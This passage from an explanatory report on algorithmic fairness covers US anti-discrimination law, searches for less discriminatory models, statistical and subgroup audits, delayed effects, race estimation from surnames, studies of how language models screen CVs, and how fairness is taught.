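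The argument against this is that the developer has a discriminatory purpose. The Supreme Court said in 1979 that someone acts with such a purpose if they choose a course of action at least partly "because of" its effect on a group. A developer who changes a feature's weight because it excludes women has made the choice because of sex. The multiplier formula is a clear example, since it raises an applicant's threshold according to how closely they resemble group A. An employer that used the same formula to keep women out would be masking discrimination. Title VII protects men too, so a man could object to the version that favours women.

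Recent decisions have strengthened this argument. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious university admissions and warned that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), it held unanimously that members of a majority group do not have to meet a higher standard of proof in Title VII cases. The *Callais* ruling and the Justice Department's June 2026 opinion, both described earlier, also support the argument.

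None of these decisions concerns a model that is race-blind when used. The nearest precedent may be a case about a selective high school in Virginia. The school board, hoping to admit a more diverse class, replaced an entrance test with a system that reserved places for the top students at every middle school. Asian American students' share of offers fell from 73% to 54%. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023, finding neither a disparate impact on Asian American students nor an intent to discriminate against them. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, with two justices dissenting.

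An employer is therefore in the weakest legal position if it forces a model to reach a fixed racial ratio, even if the finished model does not use race. Its position is stronger if it compares several models that work equally well before using any, and picks the one with the smallest disparity. No court has yet considered such a model, so neither position is secure.

### Rewarding hair length

Even if blind models are lawful, they can be unfair to some of the people they are supposed to help. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, simulated an employer that hires based on work experience, which men have more of on average. An ordinary model was 96% accurate, but it hired women at only 26% of the men's rate. The researchers then trained a model to equalise the rates, using sex during training but not when making decisions.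 This model hired women at 105% of the men's rate, but its accuracy fell to 74%.

The new model reached parity by giving applicants credit for long hair, which was irrelevant to the job but more common among women. It rejected some short-haired women whom the first model would have hired, and it hired some long-haired men whom the first model would have rejected.

In the hiring example, group B is women, 400 of whom report a career break, compared with 50 of the men. Suppose that breaks are unrelated to ability and that the present model ignores them. The employer wants to select men and women at equal rates while filling the same 780 places, but it can't use sex in its decisions. It can do this by accepting a random 53% of the rejected applicants who have had a break and rejecting a random 26% of the selected applicants who haven't.

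| | Selected before | Selected after |
|---|---|---|
| Women with a career break (400) | 112 | 266 |
| Women without a career break (600) | 168 | 124 |
| Men with a career break (50) | 25 | 38 |
| Men without a career break (950) | 475 | 352 |

Both groups now have a selection rate of 39%, but 44 women have lost their places because their careers look like most men's.

Group thresholds avoid this because they leave the order of candidates within each group unchanged. Lipton and colleagues conclude that, where the law permits, treating groups differently openly is better than doing so through proxies. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) extends the argument to incentives. A university admissions model that is blind to gender might favour applicants from branches of computer science that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those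 from machine learning. This would penalise women for having entered a male-dominated field.

There are good replies to parts of this argument. US employers mostly can't use group thresholds, so they have to choose between a blind correction and none. Whether a proxy is irrelevant also depends on the labels. If the model subtracts points for career breaks because it was trained on biased managers' ratings, removing that penalty corrects an error. A developer can check this by comparing, within each sex, how people with and without a break perform on a measure that doesn't come from those managers. If breaks make no difference, the model should neither penalise nor reward them. A developer can also leave disparity out of the training, and instead train many ordinary models and compare their disparities afterwards.

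### Many models with the same accuracy

Most prediction problems have many models that perform about equally well but make different decisions about individuals, which researchers call model multiplicity. For example, models that are each right about eight people out of ten can differ in which two they get wrong, and there are 45 possible pairs. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that a model with a disparate impact therefore almost always has an equally accurate alternative with less disparate impact, which they call a less discriminatory algorithm.

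In the hiring example, the employer makes 160 mistakes about group B by rejecting 90 qualified people and selecting 70 unqualified ones. A model that rejected 40 qualified people and selected 120 unqualified ones would be just as accurate. It would select 38% of group B instead of 28%, and the ratio of selection rates would rise from 0.56 to 0.76. But it may be less useful, because it would lower precision in group B from 75% to 68%, which matters if a poor hire costs the employer more than a missed one.

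To search for such models, a developer varies choices she has to make anyway, such as which features to use, how to handle missing data and which training settings to use. She then compares the resulting models on disparity as well as accuracy. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi et al., 2025) recommends also comparing different families of model, which takes less work than tuning one family thoroughly.

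Black and colleagues want the law to require organisations to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory alternatives before using a model with a disparate impact. Rejected applicants rarely have the data or expertise to find an alternative, while developers already test many models to improve accuracy. They cite Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess loans. An independent monitor found alternatives to Upstart's model that performed comparably with less disparity, although the search covered only part of the development process. Black and colleagues accept that large reductions in disparity are not guaranteed. A very accurate model has few errors to redistribute, nobody knows in advance which changes will help, and searching costs money.

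Lenders have the most experience of such searches. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), based on 35 interviews, reports that US financial institutions have basic safeguards that are largely absent in other industries, but that their ways of searching for alternatives vary widely. They also vary in how much accuracy they will give up. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists three standards that recur in practice:

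- the alternative's performance is within one or two percentage points of the present model's;
- it is within the present model's margin of error;
- it is better than an earlier version that the institution used.

For the hiring model, one or two percentage points is 20 to 40 extra mistakes among 2,000 applicants, and the margin of error is about 34 mistakes. The rival model makes only ten more mistakes, so it would be acceptable under either standard, but the Justice Department's reading of the law would let the employer reject it.

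### Why measured results cannot define an alternative

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, show that comparing two models' results on existing data is not enough to identify a less discriminatory algorithm. Suppose a court measures accuracy on the records used to develop a model and disparity on the people the model has since assessed. A claimant could propose a rule that selects everyone in the second dataset but, in the first, only those who turned out to be qualified. The rule has perfect accuracy on the first dataset and no disparity on the second, but it is useless for new applicants. No court would accept it, but a very flexible model can memorise its data in much the same way, so no clear line separates this rule from an ordinary overfitted model.

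Developers normally test models on held-out records to check whether the results will hold for new people, but in a lawsuit both sides may already have seen all the records. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that a court can reasonably project to be at least as accurate as the present model and to have a significantly smaller disparity. Comparing two models of the same type is fairly safe. If a claimant proposes replacing a simple logistic regression with a complex neural network, the court also has to ask whether the network's advantage would hold for new people.

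Laufer and colleagues recommend using development data to judge past conduct, and all the data to decide what to do next. Suppose an employer has two models that look identical in development, and picks one arbitrarily. A year later, the records of real applicants suggest that the other would have had less disparity. The employer then has a good reason to switch models, but the records are poor evidence that it did anything wrong.

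Employers may object that accuracy and equal selection rates are bound to conflict when base rates differ. This is true only of very accurate models. Let a model's utility be its true positive rate minus λ times its false positive rate, where λ is the weight on false positives. An alternative with no disparity and at least the same utility exists, if randomised decisions are allowed, whenever the present model's utility is no higher than

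1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (difference in base rates)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups with the higher and lower base rate, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of qualified and unqualified people. In the hiring example, with λ = 1, the limit is 1 − (1,000/1,200) × 0.2, or 0.83. The present model's utility is 0.76 − 0.14, or 0.62. That is below the limit, so the limit alone doesn't rule out a better model.

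That is little reassurance, because the theorem allows for decisions that no real model could make, including decisions based on knowing who is qualified. With the scores assumed earlier, equalising the selection rates raised the number of mistakes from 360 to at least 492. To make fewer mistakes while keeping the rates equal, the employer would need a model that uses information not reflected in the present scores.

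Finding the least discriminatory model is also computationally hard. Laufer and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. But they also proved that, with full information about the population, a developer can efficiently get as close to the best answer as she likes. An employer can't justify using a model that is far from the best by saying that the best one is hard to find.

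### Reductions that vanish on new data

When a developer measures many models and picks the one with the lowest disparity, that low figure is partly due to luck. Suppose 100 models all have a true disparity of 22 points, and she measures each on a fresh sample of 500 people from each group. Chance shifts each measurement by about 3 points, so the lowest of the 100 measurements will be around 14 or 15 points. Reusing one sample for all the models weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

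Laufer and colleagues tested how much of a reduction in disparity remains on new data. They trained 10,000 versions of each model, either on random resamples of the training data or with different random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices). They drew 100 versions at a time, picked the one with the smallest gap on one set of held-out records, and measured its gap on another set. The table compares that model with the average of the 100, using census incomes and the much smaller German credit dataset.

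| Model and search | Change in gap, census | Picked model still had the smallest gap, census | Change in gap, German credit | Picked model still had the smallest gap, German credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, resampled | −4.5 points | 73% | −0.2 points | 1.1% |
| Logistic regression, resampled | −1.7 points | 64% | −1.4 points | 1.8% |
| Random forest, resampled | −1.0 points | 37% | −0.6 points | 1.3% |
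| Random forest, new seeds | −0.6 points | 30% | +0.2 points | 0.4% |

All the reductions in disparity on the census data were statistically significant. The random forests also gained slightly in utility, while logistic regression lost some. None of the changes on the German data was significant. The search there found the best of 100 models about 1% of the time, no better than picking one at random, and the models had little disparity to remove.

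Even the successful searches often passed over a model that later proved less discriminatory. A court that found such a model in a developer's files should not treat it as proof of bad faith.

Under multiplicity, two models that each make 360 mistakes among 2,000 people could disagree about as many as 720 of them, so a rejected applicant might have been selected by a model trained with a different random seed. This supports searching for a model with less disparity, because nobody is entitled to the first model that a developer happened to train. But switching models for a small reduction in disparity can arbitrarily change many individual decisions. An employer that switches should measure both how many decisions change and how much the disparity falls.

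### Proving that no better model exists

Random retraining can't show that a better model doesn't exist. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) uses an exact search for linear models, which add up weighted features. The search is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Here, the decision about each person is a variable that must be 0 or 1 and is determined by the weights. The program minimises disparity while keeping the false positive and false negative rates within set limits. The solver can rule out whole ranges of weights at once, so it either finds a better model or proves that there is none.

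The proof holds only for linear models and the dataset used. An alternative that narrowly outperforms the current model on that dataset may do no better on new data. The exact method also doesn't scale to large neural networks.

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, first released in December 2025, ask instead when a developer has searched enough. She trains one acceptably accurate model after another and keeps the one with the smallest gap. She should stop when the expected gain from one more model is no longer worth its cost. That gain is

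(chance that the next model beats the best so far) × (average improvement if it does)

She knows neither quantity, so the method puts a ceiling on each. The improvement can't be more than the best gap so far, since a gap can't fall below zero. After t models, for t of 2 or more, the chance of beating the best is at most

1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

where δ is the accepted risk that the ceiling fails at any point in the search. Because the guarantee covers every value of t at once, the developer can check after each model and stop whenever she likes.

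Suppose the employer's best model so far has a gap of 15 points, and δ is 5%. After 100 models, the chance that another will improve on the best is at most 7.4%, so the expected gain is at most 1.1 points. If the employer considers half a point too little to justify training another model, it can stop after about 250, assuming the best gap hasn't changed. If it can also assume better models are rarer than worse ones, the limit on the expected gain halves and about 110 models are enough.

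Hays and colleagues trained about 4 million models on census, employment and mortgage data, comparing White people with everyone else. The gap between the two groups often varied by about 20 percentage points between the best and worst models of the same type, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5. After about 60 models, the true gain from training another had fallen to hundredths of a percentage point. The method usually trained tens of models more than necessary, which hardly matters when training is cheap. All 4 million models cost about $165 in computing time, but the researchers used only 3,000 records at a time, and commercial models can use millions.

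With limited data, the method guarantees that the ceiling will fail in at most 5% of searches. For ordinary models, it never failed on mortgage data, but it failed in 16% to 38% of searches on employment data, and in up to 48% when the models also had a fairness constraint. The researchers attribute the failures to an artefact of their simulation that breaks one of the method's assumptions, and they expect the ceiling to fail less often in real searches. They have not shown this yet, so a court should treat the certificate as evidence of effort, not as proof.

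The certificate also covers only the training procedure the developer chose. An employer could retrain a model thousands of times on managers' biased ratings and certify that further retraining is pointless, without ever trying a better target.

### What a claimant can show with little data

A rejected applicant usually can't see the employer's model or afford to build a rival. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, propose estimating what a better model could achieve without training one of the same size. The claimant needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the contested model's size and the amount of data behind it. She trains small models with different penalties on disparity and plots the lowest loss she can reach at each gap. She then fits the curve

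loss = C₁ + C₂/N^C₃ + C₂/D^C₄ + f(gap)

where N is the size of the model, D is the number of training records, and f is a curve of known form with three more constants. Putting the contested model's size and data into the formula gives an estimate of what its developer could have achieved. If the employer's model has a gap of 22 points and the curve reaches the same loss at 12, there was room for a large reduction.

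The formula has seven constants, so in principle seven small models are enough to fit it. The experiments used far more, with 100 different penalties and three runs of each. They used only synthetic data, with 10,000 people and 20 features, and varied the size of the models but not the amount of data. The fitted curves followed the results closely. But several sets of constants fitted about equally well, and these could give different predictions when a claimant extrapolates to a much larger model. Cen and colleagues consider the method conservative because real developers can usually beat the small models' results, but the extrapolation could still be wrong.

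Another approach is a formal hypothesis test. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) tests whether the data contradict the assumption that no less discriminatory alternative exists. The test allows for missing outcomes, such as the performance of people the employer never hired. With few records, such a test may well miss an alternative that does exist, so an employer shouldn't present a failure to find one as proof that its model is the best available.

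Courts have not said whether they would accept an estimated curve in place of an actual alternative model. Cen and colleagues suggest that even if courts reject the curve, it could help a claimant persuade a judge to order the employer to hand over its data. They also point out that uncertainty since *Ricci* discourages employers from looking for alternatives themselves, which leaves more of the search to the people with the least information.

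## Checking whether a fairness constraint worked

Suppose the employer in the hiring example has corrected its model, and the gap in selection rates on held-out records has shrunk from 22 points to 5. The improvement may be due to chance, or the average may hide a subgroup that the model treats badly. The employer may have narrowed the gap only by rejecting capable people in group A. The gap may also widen again when different people apply or when managers overrule the model. Checking for chance first makes sense because every later check relies on the same kind of measurement.

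### How far chance could move the figures

A selection rate measured on a sample is an estimate of the rate the model would produce in the long run. Its 95% interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the measured rate and n the number of people. For a rate of 28% among 50 people, the interval extends about 12 points either way.

The uncertainty in a gap combines the uncertainty in both groups' rates. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the original gap of 22 points is accurate to within about 4 points. With 50 in each, the true gap could be from 3 to 41 points and the ratio of selection rates from 0.33 to 0.95, so the employer couldn't tell whether it had met the four-fifths rule. True positive rates are even harder to measure. If 15 of the 50 people in group B are qualified, a true positive rate of 70% is uncertain by about 23 points, and the formula is only approximate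 for so few people.

Small samples also make corrections look successful. With 50 people in each group, a gap of 5 points is not statistically significant, but neither is a gap of 15. To measure a gap to within 5 points when selection rates are near 39%, the employer needs about 730 people in each group.

Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reviewed fairness evaluations of hiring tools and found that 75% of the results had no estimate of variability. That omission can change a decision. If the estimated ratio is 0.85, the chance that the true ratio is below 0.8 is roughly 16% with a standard error of 0.05 and 31% with a standard error of 0.10.

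### Subgroups that the averages hide

A model can select men and women equally often, and Black and White people equally often, while rejecting every Black woman. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women. Their example model selects only the Black men and the White women, so it selects half of each race and half of each sex. Milder versions occur in practice. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), in later experiments reweighing, adversarial debiasing and post-processing often satisfied a constraint for single groups but violated it for combinations of them.

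Ten yes-or-no attributes divide people into 1,024 groups, many of them nearly empty, so an auditor can't simply demand equality for every combination. Kearns and colleagues weight each subgroup's disparity by its size:

(subgroup's share of the population) × |overall selection rate − subgroup's selection rate| ≤ γ

where γ is a limit that the developer sets. For Black women in the example, the left side is 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.125. To check equal opportunity instead, the auditor applies the formula to qualified people only.

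To find the worst-treated subgroup, the auditor trains a second model to predict the first model's decisions from the protected attributes alone. In the example, guessing "rejected" for everybody is right half the time. Guessing "rejected" for Black women and "selected" for everyone else is right 75% of the time, and this rule identifies the subgroup. Kearns and colleagues proved that this search is as hard as a learning problem that no known method solves quickly in every case, though ordinary training methods often work on real data.

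They also built the search into training by extending the reductions loop described earlier, so that each round penalizes the learner for the subgroup with the largest violation. They tested this on 1,994 US communities, predicting which had high rates of violent crime and defining subgroups by 18 attributes related to race. The models were more accurate than predicting low crime everywhere, which is wrong 30% of the time, and kept false positive rates similar across subgroups. They measured both results on the training records, so the experiment is evidence that the search works but not that the fairness carries over to new cases.

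Weighting by size can hide large disparities in small subgroups. With 2,000 applicants, an overall selection rate of 39% and γ set at 0.01, the employer could reject all 40 members of a subgroup and still pass, because the subgroup's share of applicants times the gap in selection rates is only 0.02 × 0.39 = 0.0078. As with a search for proxies, some of the disparities an audit finds will be due to chance, so the auditor should search for the worst subgroup in one half of the records and measure its disparity in the other half.

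For scores, the corresponding condition is multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced. As described earlier, scores can be calibrated for a whole group and still be unfair to people within it. Multicalibration requires accurate scores within every sufficiently large subgroup that a simple rule can pick out, such as any combination of four attributes, whether or not the law protects them. For each subgroup S and each score v,

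|v − average true probability among members of S who score v| ≤ α

where α is the permitted error. The algorithm looks for a subgroup and a score that break this condition, corrects the scores of those people, and repeats until it finds no more. Suppose 200 applicants score 0.4 and 80 of them are qualified, so the score is right on average. Among the 50 who went to evening college, however, 30 are qualified. The algorithm raises those 50 to 0.6. Of the other 150, only 50 are qualified, so it lowers their score to 0.33.

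Each correction brings the scores closer to the true probabilities, so the process ends and loses almost no accuracy. In the researchers' guarantee, squaring the number of subgroups only doubles the number of records required, but halving α multiplies it by about 45. Multicalibration doesn't equalise selection or error rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say it does not address unfair data, so it would not correct for managers' biased ratings.

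### Parity reached by making people worse off

A gap between two groups can close because one group does better or because the other does worse. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call the second outcome levelling down. They describe a hypothetical model for lung cancer screening that misses more future cancers among Black patients than among White ones. The hospital can flag more Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. If a gap remains after the hospital has done all it can this way, it can close the gap by flagging fewer White patients. More White patients would then have undetected cancers, and no Black patient would benefit.

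Standard methods tend to reach equality partly by making the better-placed group worse off because, as the hiring example showed, the most accurate way to reach equality often includes rejecting people from that group. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran Fairlearn's introductory example, which applies the reductions loop to census data, under three different constraints, and the better-placed group did worse each time. Reweighing in AI Fairness 360 had the same effect on German credit data. The worse-placed group gained in these runs. They also cite more damaging evidence from image recognition, a study in which most methods lowered the average true positive rate of every group.

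The size of the gap alone doesn't show any of this, since true positive rates of 80% and 80% produce the same gap as 60% and 60%. The developer should publish each group's rates before and after the correction, then ask whether one group's loss was necessary for the other's gain. The equalized odds lottery described earlier brought both groups to a true positive rate of 72.7%, partly by rejecting 45 people from group A whom the employer had selected. If the employer could hire 845 people, it could hire those 45 without changing any decision about group B, so rejecting them helped nobody. If it has only 800 places, rejecting them made room for people from group B, and the objection is much weaker.

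Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing the limit on the gap between groups with a minimum rate for every group. An employer that required a true positive rate of at least 75% would have to improve its treatment of group B but would have no reason to change how it treats group A. A gap could remain, so the employer would have to justify 75% as high enough.

### Effects that appear later

A correction that works on today's applicants may fail on next year's, even if the model stays the same. Suppose the employer used the adjustment described earlier to equalise selection rates at 39%, which left group B with a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 24%. If better recruitment then raises the share of qualified people in group B from 30% to 50%, the same model will select about 49% of group B and still 39% of group A. The employer should repeat its measurements at fixed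 intervals and whenever the mix of applicants changes.

Decisions can also change the people they affect. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied a bank whose loans alter its customers' credit scores. A borrower who repays gains points and one who defaults loses them. If ρ is the chance of repayment, c₊ the gain and c₋ the (negative) change after a default, a loan changes a borrower's score on average by

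c₊ρ + c₋(1 − ρ)

Adding this up over everyone who gets a loan, and dividing by the size of the group, gives the change in the group's average score.

Suppose repaying a loan adds 50 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting removes 100. A loan then raises a borrower's score on average if their chance of repaying is above two-thirds. In a disadvantaged group of 100 people, 10 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance and 70 have a 50% chance. The bank lends first to the people most likely to repay.

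| Loans to the group | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|
| 10 | +3.5 |
| 30 | +4.5 |
| 48 | 0 |
| 60 | −3.0 |

A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan needs an 80% chance of repayment to break even, so it would make only the first ten loans. A fairness constraint that raised the number of loans to 30 would help the disadvantaged group, but raising it to 60, to match the 60% of the other group that gets loans, would leave the disadvantaged group worse off than if the bank had ignored fairness.

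Liu and colleagues proved that both demographic parity and equal opportunity can raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. In some settings, only demographic parity lowers it. They also found that harm is less likely if the bank has underestimated how likely the group is to repay. For example, if the 30 people added in the last row really had a 70% chance of repaying, the 60 loans would raise the group's average score by 6 points.

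The model covers one round of lending, treats a refusal as harmless, and assumes the bank knows how a loan affects each borrower. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) drops the last assumption and estimates the effects from past decisions. An employer could similarly follow the people it hired because of the correction and compare their pay and length of service with those of similar applicants it turned away.

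Later effects can also favour a fairness constraint. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, November 2026) compares lending policies after each has changed its own pool of borrowers. It first considers constraints that never reduce lending to any group. If a loan to a disadvantaged applicant at the lender's break-even point leaves that person less costly to the lender than a refusal would, a policy that gives fairness too little weight ends up worse than a fairer one, which does at least as well for both the lender and fairness. If the constraint can also reduce lending to the better-placed group, this result also requires the lender's gain on one group to exceed its loss on the other.

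However, Valdrighi and colleagues show that if a lender measures success by accuracy, its results can improve because borrowers have become less creditworthy, since people whose finances have collapsed are easy to classify correctly. An evaluation should therefore track what happens to borrowers as well as how well the model predicts.

### What managers do with the advice

Most employers use a model's output as advice, so equal recommendations don't guarantee equal hiring, and checking only the model can miss a disparity. Suppose the corrected model recommends 390 people from each group, and managers reject 10% of those from group A and 30% of those from group B. The employer then hires 351 people from A and 273 from B, a ratio of 0.78.

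Managers may also follow a biased model too readily. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) cites an experiment in which biased recommendations from language models changed CV reviewers' decisions. Human review therefore cannot replace testing the model. The employer should record the recommendation, the final decision and the reason for any difference, and compare how often managers overrule the model in each group. It also helps to have some managers assess a random sample of applications before seeing the score, to show how much it changes their decisions and in which direction.

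### Measuring without group data

All these checks require knowing who belongs to which group. Where nobody recorded this, US investigators often estimate race from surnames and addresses with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It starts with the census breakdown of people with a given surname, then adjusts it for where the person lives. Suppose that, of the Black and White Americans with a certain surname, 60% are Black, and that White Americans are three times as likely as Black Americans to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The estimated chance that the applicant is Black is

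0.6 × 1 / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3) = 33%

Errors in these estimates distort the measured disparity. If the method misclassified a random 20% of each group in the hiring example, the apparent selection rates would be 46% and 32%, and the gap would shrink from 22 points to 13. In practice, the method tends to miss Black people who live in mainly White neighbourhoods, so its errors aren't random. If those people are richer than average and a lender approves them more often, leaving them out of the Black group makes the gap look larger than it is. An auditor can test the method on people whose race is known and report a range of possible gaps. Auditors can't usefully infer disability from names and addresses, so there is no good alternative to asking people about it.

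The law sometimes limits asking people about their protected attributes. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025), a study of US enforcement actions, notes that credit law bars lenders from considering these attributes, which also discourages them from collecting the data. Mortgages are an exception, because lenders must report data on applicants under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. Researchers used those reports to study racial disparities at credit unions, and borrowers later cited the findings in a lawsuit against Navy Federal Credit Union. The insurer Allstate kept no record of its customers' race, so nobody could identify and notify the affected customers when it settled a discrimination case in 2007.

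EU data protection law gives special protection to data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not to data on sex or age. The AI Act of 2024 allowed providers of high-risk systems, which include hiring software, to process specially protected data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. Providers must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. The European Commission proposed that the 2026 amendments to the Act extend this permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. An employer should check the final wording before collecting any of this data.

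### Weak benchmark datasets

The reputation of many methods in this report rests on tests with a few old datasets. The best known is Adult, the 1994 census data that researchers use to predict who earned more than $50,000. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) showed that moving this threshold changes both the size of the disparity and how well a correction appears to work. An income of $50,000 was around the 76th percentile for the population as a whole but the 89th for women, so a model that labels every woman a low earner is correct for about 89% of them.

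The COMPAS data have the problems described earlier, including labels based on arrests and racial groups with very few members. A small improvement on either dataset is therefore little reason to prefer one method over another.

Ding and colleagues built replacement datasets from the American Community Survey, the US Census Bureau's large yearly survey. The tasks include predicting income, employment and health insurance coverage. The data cover every state and several years, so researchers can correct a model in one place or year and test it in another. Cruz and Hardt used these datasets, which is one reason to give their comparison of methods more weight than earlier ones. But employers and lenders don't make decisions by predicting income brackets, so a developer still has to test the chosen method on the organisation's own records.

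### Whether the screener finds qualified people

A screener that picks applicants at random will pass every test of equality between groups, given enough applicants, so an employer also has to check that its screener can distinguish better candidates from worse ones.

Castleman, Shen and colleagues tested nine language models in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (February 2026). For each of 186 real job advertisements, they generated a CV that met exactly the listed requirements. They then removed one to three required qualifications, or added one to three preferred ones, to create pairs in which one candidate was better by construction. The models could choose either candidate or decline to choose.

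When the candidates differed by one qualification, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, picked the better candidate in about 90% of pairs, and Llama 3.3 70B did so in about 47%. When they differed by three, the figures were 99% and 82%. Most mistakes were refusals to choose, which a human reviewer could resolve. On real CVs that job seekers had posted online, accuracy was 9 percentage points lower on average. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so current models may well do better.

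Castleman and colleagues also gave the models equally qualified candidates who differed only in signs of race and sex. Most models failed to recognise the tie in more than 10% of pairs. When they had to choose, several favoured Black candidates and women, while GPT-5 showed almost no preference. A model can be good at spotting the better candidate and still favour one group when candidates are equal, so an employer has to test for both.

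How the employer phrases the question matters as much as which model it uses. For an audit released in November 2026, Roy and colleagues generated 210 CVs for 14 jobs in India and tested four recent open models. Scores from 0 to 100 responded to changes in qualifications much better than pass-or-fail decisions did. For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3 gave an average score of 72 to a CV that met the requirements and 59.5 to one that lacked three of them, but it shortlisted both every time. The cut-off that best matched a model's own shortlisting decisions ranged from 53 to 73 across the models, so an employer that changes models has to reset its threshold.

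In side-by-side comparisons, all four models chose the stronger candidate more often when that CV came second. When the stronger CV came first, two of them chose the weaker candidate or a tie more than half the time. This could cause discrimination if the employer's software lists applicants in an order related to group membership, such as alphabetically by surname. The employer can run each comparison in both orders and send any pair with conflicting results to a person.

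Roy and colleagues also compared surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which the constitution protects, with other surnames. They found no statistically significant difference overall, but some individual scores varied widely. GPT-OSS-120B scored two versions of a weakened CV 55 and 78, although they differed only in surname. The researchers picked out such cases afterwards, and there were large differences in both directions, so these cases are better evidence of unreliable scoring than of caste bias. Either problem would give an applicant who lost an interview because of it reason to complain.

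### What legal investigators lack

Academic tests usually assume complete data and full access to the model, but investigators rarely have either. Chien and colleagues analysed 15 US lawsuits, complaints and regulatory actions over algorithmic discrimination and identified five problems that research has not solved for investigators: finding an equally accurate model with less disparity, tracing bias from one system into another, measuring disparate impact in a way a court will accept, working with incomplete information, and estimating missing group data.

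The second problem is that companies feed one score into another. Tenants in Massachusetts sued SafeRent, a screening company, over a score that drew on credit histories. They argued that past discrimination had left Black and Hispanic applicants with worse credit, and that the score ignored the housing vouchers that guaranteed part of their rent. SafeRent settled for $2.28 million and agreed to change how it scores voucher holders. Most fairness methods correct one model at a time, and there is no established way to measure how much disparity each score adds when several are combined this way.

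Any disparate impact claim requires proof that a practice caused a disparity, which is also harder to establish when the model is complex. In 2021 New York's financial regulator investigated complaints that the Apple Card discriminated against women. It used regression analysis to compare applicants with similar incomes, debts and credit scores, and found no unlawful discrimination. That method suited a fairly simple lending policy. Meta used a model to select who saw housing advertisements, and its settlement with the Justice Department instead required it to build a system that reduced differences between the people eligible to see an advertisement and those who saw it.

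The 15 cases are not a representative sample, since many complaints and settlements never reach a searchable database. Several ended in settlements, so they show more about what investigators struggled to obtain than about what evidence a judge would accept. Missing records were a recurring problem. A company may have replaced the model that rejected an applicant, or kept outcomes for only some years, and the measured disparity can depend on which years it kept. If an employer keeps each version of its model, with the threshold, scores and final decisions, it can repeat its own checks and an investigator can test the system.

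## Teaching people to recognise bias and apply fairness constraints

Good records and tests help only if someone in the organisation knows how to use them. Garrett, Beard and Fiesler compare the two main ways universities teach the subject, which are separate courses on AI ethics and ethics sessions inside technical courses. Many engineers have had neither and hope to learn from fairness software. Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) surveyed people who build models for a living in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, and 32 of 39 said they would explore a fairness toolkit to learn the concepts.

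### Separate courses

The best-known textbook is *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan. Students who work through it should be able to explain why fairness criteria conflict and to question whether an organisation should automate a decision at all. Its legal chapter, *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, treats the US as a case study and argues that fairness work shouldn't stop at legal compliance. Readers may skip the chapter on a first reading, but an engineer who does could easily recommend a correction that US law forbids employers to use, such as separate thresholds for men and women.

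Courses have little reading in common. Andrews, Kanubala and colleagues (2025), in *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education*, collected 24 syllabi from 16 US institutions. Four courses used Cathy O'Neil's popular book *Weapons of Math Destruction* as a main reading, and three used the textbook. Eight courses came from departments outside computer science, such as law, public policy and biostatistics. The researchers had a language model score the syllabi, and clarity of course goals was among the lowest-scoring areas. These scores may be unreliable, because the same model counted more syllabi than existed when asked for simple totals.

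*Teaching Responsible Data Science* (2019) describes a course that Lewis and Stoyanovich designed for students who may never have studied machine learning. The course has two weeks on preparing and checking data and three on fairness and diversity. It previews the impossibility results at the start so that students don't expect technology alone to solve the problem. The main project is about whether people can interpret an automated decision system, so practice in correcting one has to come from other assignments.

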